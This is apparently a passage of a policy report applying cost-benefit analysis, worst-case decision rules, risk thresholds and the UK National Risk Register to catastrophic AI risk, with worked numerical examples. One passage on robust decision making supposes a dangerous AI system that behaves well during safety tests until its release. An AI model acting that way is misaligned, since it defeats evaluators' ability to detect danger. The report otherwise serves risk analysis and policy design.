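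Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, its expected value is finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, for example if it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely.

In the same symposium, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. He had conceded in 2009 that a limit removes the infinity, but warned that the answer could still be very large and would depend on where the analyst set the limit.

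### Capping the loss at extinction

Extinction limits the loss in an AI analysis that counts only people alive today, because the death toll cannot exceed the current population. The example rule's loss of $3,400 trillion is already such a limit. However, the analyst still has to choose a value for survival, as Weitzman warned.

The next table applies his formula to US residents, assuming that each consumes $40,000 a year. The last column shows what they would pay to remove a 1-in-34,000 risk of extinction:

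| Value of survival, in years of consumption (λ) | Share of consumption given up to remove a 0.5% risk | Payment to remove a 1-in-34,000 risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | $40 billion |
| 250 (a VSL of $10 million) | 56% | $99 billion |
| 1,000 | 83% | $389 billion |
| 10,000 | 98% | $3.1 trillion |

The second row nearly matches the example rule's $100 billion cost because both use the same VSL. Weitzman thought λ could be accurate to within a factor of ten at best, and an error that large is enough to change whether the rule passes. Counting foreigners or future generations would raise the limit further.

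Capping losses at extinction also assumes that no outcome could be worse. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny or widespread suffering would be worse than extinction needs a different limit, and has even less evidence for where to set it.

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen nightmare scenarios, but he considered climate change more serious, partly on intuition. He compared the risks by how much people know about their extremes. The extremes of asteroid risk are relatively well understood because asteroid orbits and past impacts provide good evidence. For climate change, he had 22 studies of how strongly temperatures respond to carbon dioxide. By this test, the extremes of AI risk in 2026 are understood no better than those of climate change, because surveys of researchers do not measure the danger.

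Still, fat tails are not the main source of disagreement about extinction from AI, because the analyst mainly needs the probability of one outcome. If that probability is 5%, the expected loss to US residents from extinction is $170 trillion, whatever the shape of the distribution for smaller losses. The shape of the tail matters more for cyberattacks and AI-assisted pandemics, which could kill anywhere from a few people to billions.

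### Why willingness to pay does not add up

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that it can be right to avert only three of five catastrophes even if each is worth averting on its own. Paying to avert one catastrophe leaves people poorer, so paying to avert the next one hurts more. Averting the first also makes the future richer, so the remaining catastrophes would do less harm to people's wellbeing.

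In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen unless society prevents them. Each would halve future consumption, and preventing either one costs 35% of consumption both now and later. Consumption would otherwise be 1 in both periods. Risk aversion is 2, there is no discounting, and wellbeing is

−(1/consumption now + 1/consumption later)

| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Wellbeing |
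|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

People would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either disaster alone, which is more than the 35% that preventing it would cost. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Once they have paid to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% cost, so they should prevent only one.

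For longer lists, Martin and Pindyck derive a rule that they summarize as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let w be the share of consumption people would give up forever to avert a catastrophe, and τ the share that averting it costs. With risk aversion γ above 1, define

B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−γ) − 1

Society should choose the group of catastrophes with the highest value of

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

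Suppose there are five identical catastrophes, with w at 25%, τ at 15% and γ at 2. The last column gives the permanent rise in consumption that would improve wellbeing by the same amount:

| Catastrophes averted | Most people would give up | Cost | Equivalent rise in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 13% |
| 2 | 40% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 39% | 23% |
| 4 | 57% | 48% | 22% |
| 5 | 63% | 56% | 18% |

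Averting three of the five is best. Adding up what people would pay to avert each catastrophe on its own gives 125% of their consumption, which is more than they could pay.

Choosing the best project first and then adding others can also fail, so officials have to compare whole combinations of projects. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the first of three catastrophes is the best one to avert alone, but averting only the other two is better still.

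Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven dangers, using numbers they describe as rough. The willingness to pay below assumes a risk aversion of 2:

| Catastrophe | Willingness to pay | Cost | Avert if risk aversion is 2? | Avert if it is 4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly virus | 15.9% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 3% | Yes | Yes |
| Floods | 6.1% | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Storms | 5.1% | 2% | Yes | No |
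| Climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 4% | No | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 3% | Yes | No |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 1% | No | No |

In both cases, preventing each danger passes its own cost-benefit test. Greater risk aversion favors preventing a climate catastrophe because such a catastrophe is unlikely but very damaging.

These costs are far larger than the example rule's. If firms pay $3 billion a year forever, the rule costs about 0.02% of US consumption, which would barely affect what people could spend on other protection.

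Other programs could still raise the benefit the rule needs to justify its cost. Under Martin and Pindyck's formula, a small project's benefit must exceed its cost multiplied by 1 plus the sum of the Bs for everything else society averts. If society averted all seven dangers in the table, that multiplier would be about 1.5 at a risk aversion of 2. As a rough guide, the example rule's break-even risk reduction would rise from 1 in 34,000 to about 1 in 22,000.

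### Adding AI to the list

Suppose, using invented figures, that AI adds an eighth danger, with a 2% chance each year of a disaster that permanently removes a quarter of consumption on average. In Martin and Pindyck's model with risk aversion at 2, if removing the AI danger costs 3% of consumption, society should remove it and avert the same five others as before. If nothing can remove it, society should avert all seven others, including earthquakes and climate change. People expect to be poorer in that case, so further losses would hurt them more.

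If risk aversion is 4 and the AI danger cannot be removed, the expected loss becomes infinite and the method no longer works. Martin and Pindyck avoid this by requiring that catastrophes "cannot be too fat-tailed", so their rule for choosing among dangers works only if Weitzman's problem does not arise.

The rule also fits extinction poorly. To include deaths, Martin and Pindyck treat losing a given share of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption. A disaster that killed 20% of people would then count as losing all consumption, which leaves no way to represent the death of everyone.

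Preventing one extinction risk can make preventing another more valuable, because the people saved from the second are then less likely to die from the first. Ord estimates the risks over the century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. Suppose either catastrophe would kill everyone. Removing only the AI risk would raise the chance of survival by 9.7 percentage points, but by 10 points if the pandemic risk were already gone.

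AI may also change the other dangers directly. Martin and Pindyck's framework allows one policy to reduce several risks at once, and it treats projects that make good events more likely in the same way. The table applies this idea to a version of the example rule with invented effects on other risks:

| Danger | Loss to US residents | Effect of the AI rule on its probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
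| Extinction caused by AI | $3,400 trillion | Falls by 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion |
| Pandemic that kills 1 million residents | $10 trillion | Falls by 0.6 percentage points because fewer people can design a virus | $60 billion |
| Nuclear war that kills 100 million residents | $1,000 trillion | Falls by 1 in 50,000 because armies rely less on faulty AI warning systems | $20 billion |
| Severe climate damage | $10 trillion | Rises by 0.1 percentage points because clean-energy research slows | −$10 billion |
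| Total | | | $104 billion |

The rule's benefits fall $66 billion short of its cost if the agency counts only extinction, but exceed it by $4 billion if the agency counts all four dangers. But if AI would help vaccine developers more than attackers, the rule might raise the pandemic risk by 0.6 points rather than lower it. The total benefit would then be −$16 billion, so the rule would not be worth adopting even if it were free. The probability changes are small enough for an agency to add the values in dollars without Martin and Pindyck's formula.

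To use the full method, an agency would need estimates for every major danger, including those that other departments handle. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) notes that compiling them all might be prohibitively difficult, and that leaving out one major disaster could make the whole analysis badly wrong.

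## Precautionary and worst-case decision rules

Every estimate of the example rule's benefit so far has been a loss multiplied by a probability. Critics object that any probability assigned to an AI catastrophe is invented, so the result only looks like a measurement. Economists and philosophers have proposed several decision rules that don't use probabilities. Most of them focus on the worst possible outcome, yet the example rule would fail under some of them in cases where it passes cost-benefit analysis (CBA).

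### Whether anyone can put odds on an AI catastrophe

Frank Knight drew the distinction behind this criticism in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, as a fire insurer does from records of past fires, and "uncertainty" for the rest. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), contrasting roulette with the prospect of a European war. About matters like the war, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

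Keynes described three habits that help people act despite uncertainty: they assume the future will resemble the present, trust that current prices and opinions are correct, and copy everyone else. He expected all three to fail without warning. An agency that took its probabilities from the AI Impacts survey would be relying on the third habit. A median of 1,580 opinions is steadier than one opinion, but if researchers form their views by listening to each other, those opinions provide less evidence than 1,580 independent ones would.

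The standard reply is that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because every choice implies some. An official who rejects the example rule on cost-benefit grounds acts as if it would cut extinction risk by less than 1 in 34,000, and one who adopts it acts as if it would cut the risk by more. Milton Friedman took this view, following the statistician L. J. Savage, and saw no valid distinction between risk and uncertainty. The view has practical appeal for regulators because outsiders can criticize a stated probability more easily than a hidden one.

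Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, responds that inferring probabilities from someone's choices doesn't show that they know the real odds. His two Labradors make choices about cars and strangers. An observer could work out the probabilities those choices imply, but the dogs may still be ignorant of the real dangers. Sunstein also borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the number.

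Choices don't always imply consistent odds either. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize, which suggests they expect fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they expect more than 30. They are avoiding the bets with unknown odds, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

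Sunstein's position lies between the two camps. He separates pure uncertainty, where an official can say nothing about the odds, from bounded uncertainty, where the odds fall in a known range. He thinks break-even analysis can often settle bounded cases. He considers pure uncertainty rare in regulation but suggests that AI may be an example. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

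One old suggestion for cases where probabilities are unknown is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result also depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. If the list is "AI is safe" and "AI is dangerous", the chance of danger is 50%. If the analyst splits the second item into misuse and loss of control, the chance of danger rises to 67% without any new evidence.

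### Five rules and one table

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. Under the best-known weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This leaves the choice of measure open, so an agency can follow it and still use cost-benefit analysis. Under a strong version, the uncertainty is itself a reason to act, so an activity that might cause grave harm should not go ahead unless someone has shown that it is safe.

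*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to AI as a matter of international law. It argues that the human right to life already obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk before the science is conclusive, and that AI's benefits do not justify delay. Even if courts accepted this duty, a government would still have to decide how strict its rules should be.

Three formal rules give more definite instructions:

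- **Maximin:** choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
- **Minimax regret:** for each state of the world, measure how far an option falls short of the best option in that state. This shortfall is the regret. Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
- **Hurwicz rule:** give the worst outcome a weight α between 0 and 1 and the best outcome the remaining weight, then choose the option with the highest total. The weight expresses pessimism.

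Suppose a government can permit a powerful AI system or restrict it to low-risk uses. If the system is safe, permitting it brings $20 trillion in benefits. If it is dangerous, permitting it causes a disaster that kills a million people, a loss of $10 trillion. The low-risk uses are worth $2 trillion either way.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | −$10 trillion | $20 trillion |
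| Restrict | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |

The rules give conflicting advice:

| Decision rule | Score for permitting | Score for restricting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong precautionary principle | Not shown to be safe | No grave harm | Restrict |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −$10 trillion | $2 trillion | Restrict |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | $12 trillion | $18 trillion | Permit |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | $5 trillion | $2 trillion | Permit |
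| Hurwicz, α = 0.8 | −$4 trillion | $2 trillion | Restrict |
| Expected value, 10% chance of danger | $17 trillion | $2 trillion | Permit |

The weak precautionary principle gives no verdict here. It would only stop an official from citing uncertainty as the reason to permit the system.

As the table shows, some of these rules implicitly assign probabilities. The choice changes when α passes 0.6 under the Hurwicz rule and when the chance of danger passes 60% under expected value. The two calculations are identical, so an official who refuses to estimate the danger but sets α at 0.1 makes the same choice as one who thinks the danger has a 10% chance. With two options and two states, minimax regret always gives the same answer as treating the states as equally likely. These equivalences break down in larger tables.

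The decision rules differ less if the disaster is extinction. Permitting a dangerous system then loses $3,400 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and its largest regret is $3,402 trillion, so minimax regret also leads to restriction. The Hurwicz rule does too unless α is below about 0.5%, as does expected value unless the chance of danger is below about 0.5%. The choice of decision rule makes no difference for someone who accepts the survey medians of 5% to 10% and believes that a restriction would remove the danger.

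### Weighing the best case against the worst

The lawyer Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, turns the Hurwicz rule into what he calls the α-precautionary principle. The official assigns to inaction a cost of

α × (harm in the worst case) + (1 − α) × (harm in the best case)

For climate change, Farber first assumes a worst case of $1 trillion in harm, a best case of no harm and an α of 0.5, which justifies spending $500 billion. He then considers a very optimistic official, who sets α at 0.01 and believes that warming might bring a $1 trillion benefit. If the worst case is the end of civilization, valued at a loss of $1,000 trillion, inaction still costs about $9 trillion. Farber takes the size of that loss from Nordhaus but drops a zero. Nordhaus's figure is $10,000 trillion, which raises the cost of inaction to about $99 trillion.

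Farber uses the same method to recommend a milder policy for nanotechnology, whose best case includes cancer treatments and cheap clean water. He supports safety research and limits on uses that expose the public, but not a halt to development. AI combines climate change's worst case with a best case at least as good as nanotechnology's, so the result depends on how optimistic the official's best case is. If it includes medicine that would prevent nearly all US deaths, that benefit would be worth $30 trillion a year, or $1,000 trillion in present value at a 3% discount rate. In the extinction version of the table, permitting the system is then better if α is below about 23%, whereas the threshold was 0.5% with a best case of $20 trillion.

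Farber sees an advantage in asking officials only three questions: what the best plausible case is, what the worst plausible case is, and how pessimistic to be. Ministers and voters can understand these, and OMB could publish a standard level of pessimism, α, for all agencies. But with a uniform α, an agency would have to give an unlikely AI disaster the same weight as one that most engineers expect, as long as both counted as plausible.

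### When maximin is reasonable, and whether AI qualifies

Few philosophers defend maximin for every decision. John Rawls listed three conditions that make it sensible: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. He illustrates it with a choice between a gamble that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people with no idea of the odds would give up the chance of an extra $50 to avoid the risk of a bullet.

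Sunstein accepts a similar test, under which maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the gains from the two options are not hugely different, and caution does not bring very large losses. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), he called the rule generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but named four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is likely enough or bad enough for ordinary CBA to recommend prevention anyway. The other two involve fat tails and Knightian uncertainty.

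AI only partly meets the first of Rawls's conditions, because nobody has a reliable probability but many experts would accept a range. Sunstein's idea of bounded uncertainty then applies, and the range may be enough to decide. In the extinction version of the table, an official who is sure that the danger exceeds 1% should restrict the system on expected value alone. Maximin changes the decision only for an official who suspects that the danger is below 0.5% but can't rule out a higher figure.

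The requirement that the worst case be grave is the easiest to meet, since no outcome is less acceptable than extinction. However, the cautious option must also guarantee a tolerable outcome, and a rule that binds American developers but not foreign ones doesn't guarantee that.

AI policies differ most in whether they meet the condition that caution sacrifices little. Independent evaluators, at $2 billion, easily meet it. The example rule costs a third of 1% of annual US output, which Gardiner would probably call manageable, since he says this about the much larger cost of stabilizing greenhouse gas emissions. A permanent ban fails the condition because delayed or lost medicine alone could cause millions of deaths. Sunstein rejects Gardiner's view even for climate change, where he expects rapid emissions cuts to raise energy prices and poverty. He writes that eliminating AI's worst cases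 would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

This leaves maximin open to an objection that Sunstein calls triviality. A measure that costs almost nothing needs no special rule to justify it. The evaluators would break even if they cut extinction risk by 1 in 1.7 million, so a cost-benefit analyst would probably approve them too. Maximin would make a difference mainly for expensive measures, which fail the condition.

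Past uses of maximin also call for caution. Elster applied it to nuclear power in 1983, and Gardiner suggested genetically modified crops as a suitable case. Sunstein finds both examples badly out of date. Using maximin in either case required judging how much society would lose by restricting a new technology, and an official applying it to AI would have to make the same kind of judgement.

Economists have long objected that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, meaning that no gain, however large or likely, could compensate for a slightly worse worst case. Sunstein replies that this objection does not apply under pure uncertainty, because it assumes the chooser knows the odds. He concedes that it has force when the odds are known to fall within a range. If officials know that the chance of a disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could still make them pay any price to eliminate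 the risk.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two motives that people in this debate often mix: ambiguity aversion, which is the dislike of unknown probabilities seen in Ellsberg's problem, and giving bad outcomes extra weight even when their probabilities are known. If researchers established that AI carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, someone motivated by ambiguity aversion would return to expected value, while someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight would still demand more protection than expected value supports.

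### Objections to ruling by the worst case

Worst-case rules break down when every option has the same terrible worst case. The example rule shows how. It would lower the chance of extinction without removing it, so an official has to consider three states of the world:

| | AI is dangerous, rule works | AI is dangerous, rule fails | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −$3,400 trillion | −$3,400 trillion | 0 |
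| Example rule | −$0.1 trillion | −$3,400.1 trillion | −$0.1 trillion |

The worst outcome with the regulation is extinction after spending $100 billion, which is slightly worse than extinction without the expense. Maximin therefore rejects the regulation, however likely it is to work. Maximin supports only measures that eliminate the worst case, and no proposed AI regulation is certain to do that. The Hurwicz rule also rejects the regulation at every α, because both the worst and the best outcomes are better without it. Minimax regret accepts it, because the largest regret is almost $3,400 trillion without the regulation and only $100 billion with it.

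A strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids both permitting and restricting AI, because nobody can show that either is safe. Restricting AI might leave a country without the means to stop an engineered pandemic. To choose between the two, the principle's supporters have to say which danger is more likely or more serious, which requires the estimates the principle was meant to replace.

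Some of the rules also give different results depending on how an analyst describes the decision. In the first table, minimax regret favored permitting the system. Suppose the government also considers a crash programme of defenses that would be worth $10 trillion if AI is dangerous and would waste $5 trillion if it is safe. The largest regrets become $20 trillion for permitting, $18 trillion for restricting and $25 trillion for the crash programme. The rule now favors restricting, even though the only change is the addition of an option that it rejects. A lobbyist could therefore change the result by adding an option that nobody intends to choose.

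Breaking a policy into small steps can also cause trouble. Suppose an agency reviews 50 defensive AI tools one at a time and blocks each because criminals might misuse it. Each decision avoids a worst case, but together they leave hospitals and power grids with no AI defenses.

Another danger is that regulators base policy on remote fears. Anyone can describe a catastrophe that might follow from action, and another that might follow from inaction. If possibility alone can justify a policy, regulators will respond to whichever scenario is most frightening. Sunstein has long argued that the precautionary principle often appeals to people because they neglect probability. Farber notes the opposite view, that precaution corrects a tendency to ignore unquantified dangers.

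Defenders of the precautionary principle answer with a plausibility threshold. Gardiner counts only realistic outcomes, and the philosopher Hopster reports that scholars of the principle agree on this, though on little else. An AI catastrophe would probably pass the threshold, given the results of the AI Impacts survey. But setting a threshold itself requires a rough judgement of probability, and it treats nearly equal risks very differently. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a danger just above it can dominate the decision, while one just below it is ignored.

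The other common answer is proportionality, which requires precautions to match the level of protection sought and take account of their costs. The European Commission adopted it in its 2000 statement on the precautionary principle, which also calls for examining the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. Proportionality keeps a society facing many uncertain catastrophes from spending everything on the first and having nothing left for familiar dangers that are 90% likely, a problem Sunstein describes. It also brings precaution much closer to CBA. More radically, *There is no core to precaution* argues from the variety of precautionary practices in navigation that no one formula could capture them.

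The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose a precautionary rule that keeps expected values. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) explains that they compare an option with well-understood consequences to one exposed to "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, analyzing only the known risks makes the second option look too good, so the analyst should subtract something for surprises. Suppose permitting an AI system looks $50 billion better than restricting it. Including a 1% chance of a surprise costing $10 trillion lowers the value of permitting it by $100 billion, which reverses the choice. However, the analyst has to invent the 1%, and should also allow for pleasant surprises, which new technologies have often brought.

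### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding a policy that does tolerably well across many models of the world, rather than the best policy under one. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test a policy in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, note where it does badly, and look for what those futures have in common. They then revise the policy to address that weakness and test it again.

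A small version for AI might compare three policies under four models of where the danger lies. The figures are invented net benefits in trillions of dollars:

| Policy | AI is safe | Misuse is the main danger | Loss of control is the main danger | Careless foreign rivals are the main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | −10 | −40 | 5 |
| Safety tests with power to block release | 18 | 8 | −5 | 4 |
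| Ten-year domestic ban | 2 | 2 | 2 | −8 |

Testing is the best policy under only one model, but it never falls more than $7 trillion short of the best policy. The shortfall reaches $42 trillion without a rule and $18 trillion with a ban. If officials would accept a shortfall of up to $10 trillion, testing is the only option that qualifies.

Asking what would make testing fail is more useful. Suppose the −5 in the loss-of-control column assumes that tests catch 70% of dangerous systems, and that each percentage point is worth $0.5 trillion. Testing then stays within the $10 trillion limit as long as the tests catch at least 64%. The agency can measure the detection rate and write a trigger into the rule, such as a temporary halt if trials show that the rate has fallen below 64%. Maximin would also have chosen testing here, but it would not have shown how much that choice depends on the detection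 rate.

The method still depends on judgement, because someone has to choose the models and decide what counts as tolerable. A policy may do well in most of the simulated futures because of which futures the analyst chose. For example, if every model assumes that dangerous systems behave badly during tests, the analysis won't account for a dangerous system that behaves well until its release.

### Limits on tolerable risk

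Safety regulators in other industries often set a fixed limit on risk and weigh costs only below it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose adapting this approach to the most capable AI systems. They cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

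The UK nuclear industry uses two limits for a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

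ALARP tilts a cost-benefit test toward safety. Suppose a regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the benefit. If the example rule, which costs $100 billion, cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, its benefit is $34 billion and it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. The government would still require it under ALARP, because the cost is slightly less than three times the benefit. Critics call the standard vague and say it encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

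The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts allow a rough comparison with the nuclear limits. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, they imply a yearly chance up to 2030 of about 1 in 5,000 if AI progress is slow and 1 in 400 if it is rapid. An average person's own risk of death is at least a tenth of that:

| Yearly risk of death | UK nuclear category | AI forecast in this range |
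|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | Rapid progress, at least 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Must be ALARP | Slow progress, at least 1 in 50,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | None |

The nuclear limits apply to one plant, but the forecasts cover all AI. If five developers contributed equally to the danger under rapid progress, each would impose a risk of about 1 in 20,000 and fall in the middle range. A regulator would therefore have to decide how to divide a limit among developers. The estimates are also much less certain than those for a reactor. The two nuclear limits differ by a factor of a hundred, so if experts' estimates of AI risk differ by as much, one system could fall in any of the three ranges.

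Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds, which specify the abilities (such as giving useful instructions for a biological weapon) that trigger extra safeguards. They don't want decisions about whether a company may release a model to depend on risk limits alone. Suppose the limit on added risk is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack, and that a model with a certain ability would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 50,000. The added risk is 1 in 2,500 per year, four times the limit, so a model with that ability would need safeguards that remove at least three-quarters of the added risk.

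A risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that the risk it found is acceptable. It also lets regulators treat cyberattacks and biological weapons consistently, and leaves companies free to choose their safeguards. But it gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This resembles worst-case reasoning, and they warn that it can make thresholds too strict when other obstacles would stop an attacker.

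At a 2024 summit in South Korea, 16 companies promised to define when severe risks would become intolerable, but they could base that definition on an AI system's capabilities instead of the probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 3% for how well it defined its risk tolerance. The developer promised to keep risks at an "acceptable" level without giving a number, and its framework had no criterion for AI systems that pursue unintended goals. The paper recommends stating a maximum probability for each level of harm. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits, since the public bears the risk.

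Many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes them for using inconsistent baselines. A limit on marginal risk can also fail to contain total risk if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new model may add up to 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, compared with the models already on the market. Ten releases in a row that each add 1 in 20,000 would all pass, but together they would raise the chance by 1 in 2,000, five times the limit for a single model.

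## National risk registers and the reasonable worst case

A government that wanted to set a limit on AI risk, or to evaluate a rule meant to reduce it, would need an official estimate of that risk. Many countries keep a national risk register, a list of the emergencies they consider most serious, with scores for how likely and how harmful each would be. The UK's is one of the most detailed. However, officials designed it for planning emergency responses, and its scores can't be used directly in a cost-benefit analysis.

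### How the UK government scores a risk

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios.

The department responsible for each risk first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, half the population falls ill. In the scenario for river flooding, a large urban area floods for two weeks and loses electricity and telecommunications for longer.

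The department then estimates the chance of this scenario happening at least once in the next five years. For malicious acts such as terrorism, it looks only two years ahead because those threats change faster. It also scores the harm on seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and combines them into one impact score.

Both scales run from 1 to 5. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, gives these values:

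| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The 2026 edition seems to use the same impact scale. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" impact, scored 3, still means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

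Experts from industry, charities, universities and government then challenge the department's work, looking for weak evidence and inconsistent scores. The department adds a confidence rating. The Cabinet Office, which runs the process, says officials used 25,000 pieces of data in the full assessment they finished in 2022.

The two time periods make some scores less comparable than they look. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, while a 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year. A cyber attack can therefore be 2.5 times as likely in a given year as a flood with the same likelihood score.

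### What the scores leave out

The reasonable worst case excludes human extinction from AI if officials consider it highly unlikely, however bad it would be. Despite its name, the method is therefore very different from maximin, which considers only the worst outcome. The method also leaves out milder versions of the same event, so the likelihood score gives the chance of the one chosen scenario, not the chance that some harmful flood or cyber attack will happen.

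The choice of scenario can greatly change a risk's score. Failure of the water supply went from the lowest impact score in the 2025 edition to the highest in 2026, in the same cell of the risk matrix as a pandemic, because further analysis found much larger effects on essential services.

The top impact level has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people in the UK scores 5 for deaths, the same as one that kills all 69 million residents. At roughly £2 million per death avoided, the value used for UK transport, the losses would be about £2 billion and £138 trillion.

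Below the top level, each upper limit for deaths is five times the one before. If the scale continued in the same way, the death of every UK resident would score 11 and human extinction would score 14:

| Event | Deaths | Score on the official scale | Score if the scale continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster just over the top threshold | 1,001 | 5 | 5 |
| Pandemic that infects half of UK residents and kills 1% of those infected | 345,000 | 5 | 8 |
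| Death of every UK resident | 69 million | 5 | 11 |
| Human extinction | 8.2 billion | 5 | 14 |

The last row would need a longer scale. It would also need a change in standing, because departments score mainly domestic harm, even for events abroad.

The lowest likelihood band has a similar defect, since it covers everything from 1 in 500 down to almost zero. The example rule breaks even if it cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 34,000. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the rule has to remove about 3% of it. If it is 1 in 100,000, the rule can't break even on extinction alone, even by removing all of it. Both chances score 1, so an official who knows only the score can't tell which case applies.

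### Where AI appears

AI entered the register in 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023) reported a complaint from Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, that the document "barely mentioned" AI. Jones, by then chief secretary to the prime minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament and told MPs that AI gives criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks.

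The UK government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks separately from acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and the use and capability of AI.

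That analysis does not score risks by likelihood or impact. Its compilers considered ordinary probability estimates less effective for widespread, continuous problems, so they used workshops and scenarios to explore how each risk might develop. This is reasonable for a slow change such as growing dependence on AI. It fits loss of control less well, because an AI system could escape its developers' control in a single event. The register lists a similar event, the escape of a pathogen from a laboratory, as an acute risk.

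AI also appears as something that makes acute risks worse. Departments must explain how chronic risks interact with each emergency on the list. The UK government says AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. But the likelihood bands are wide enough to hide a large change. The new entry for a cyber attack on data centres has a likelihood of 5% to 25%, so AI could raise the chance from 6% to 24% without changing the score. The score also doesn't show how much of that chance is due to AI, which an analyst assessing an AI rule would need to know.

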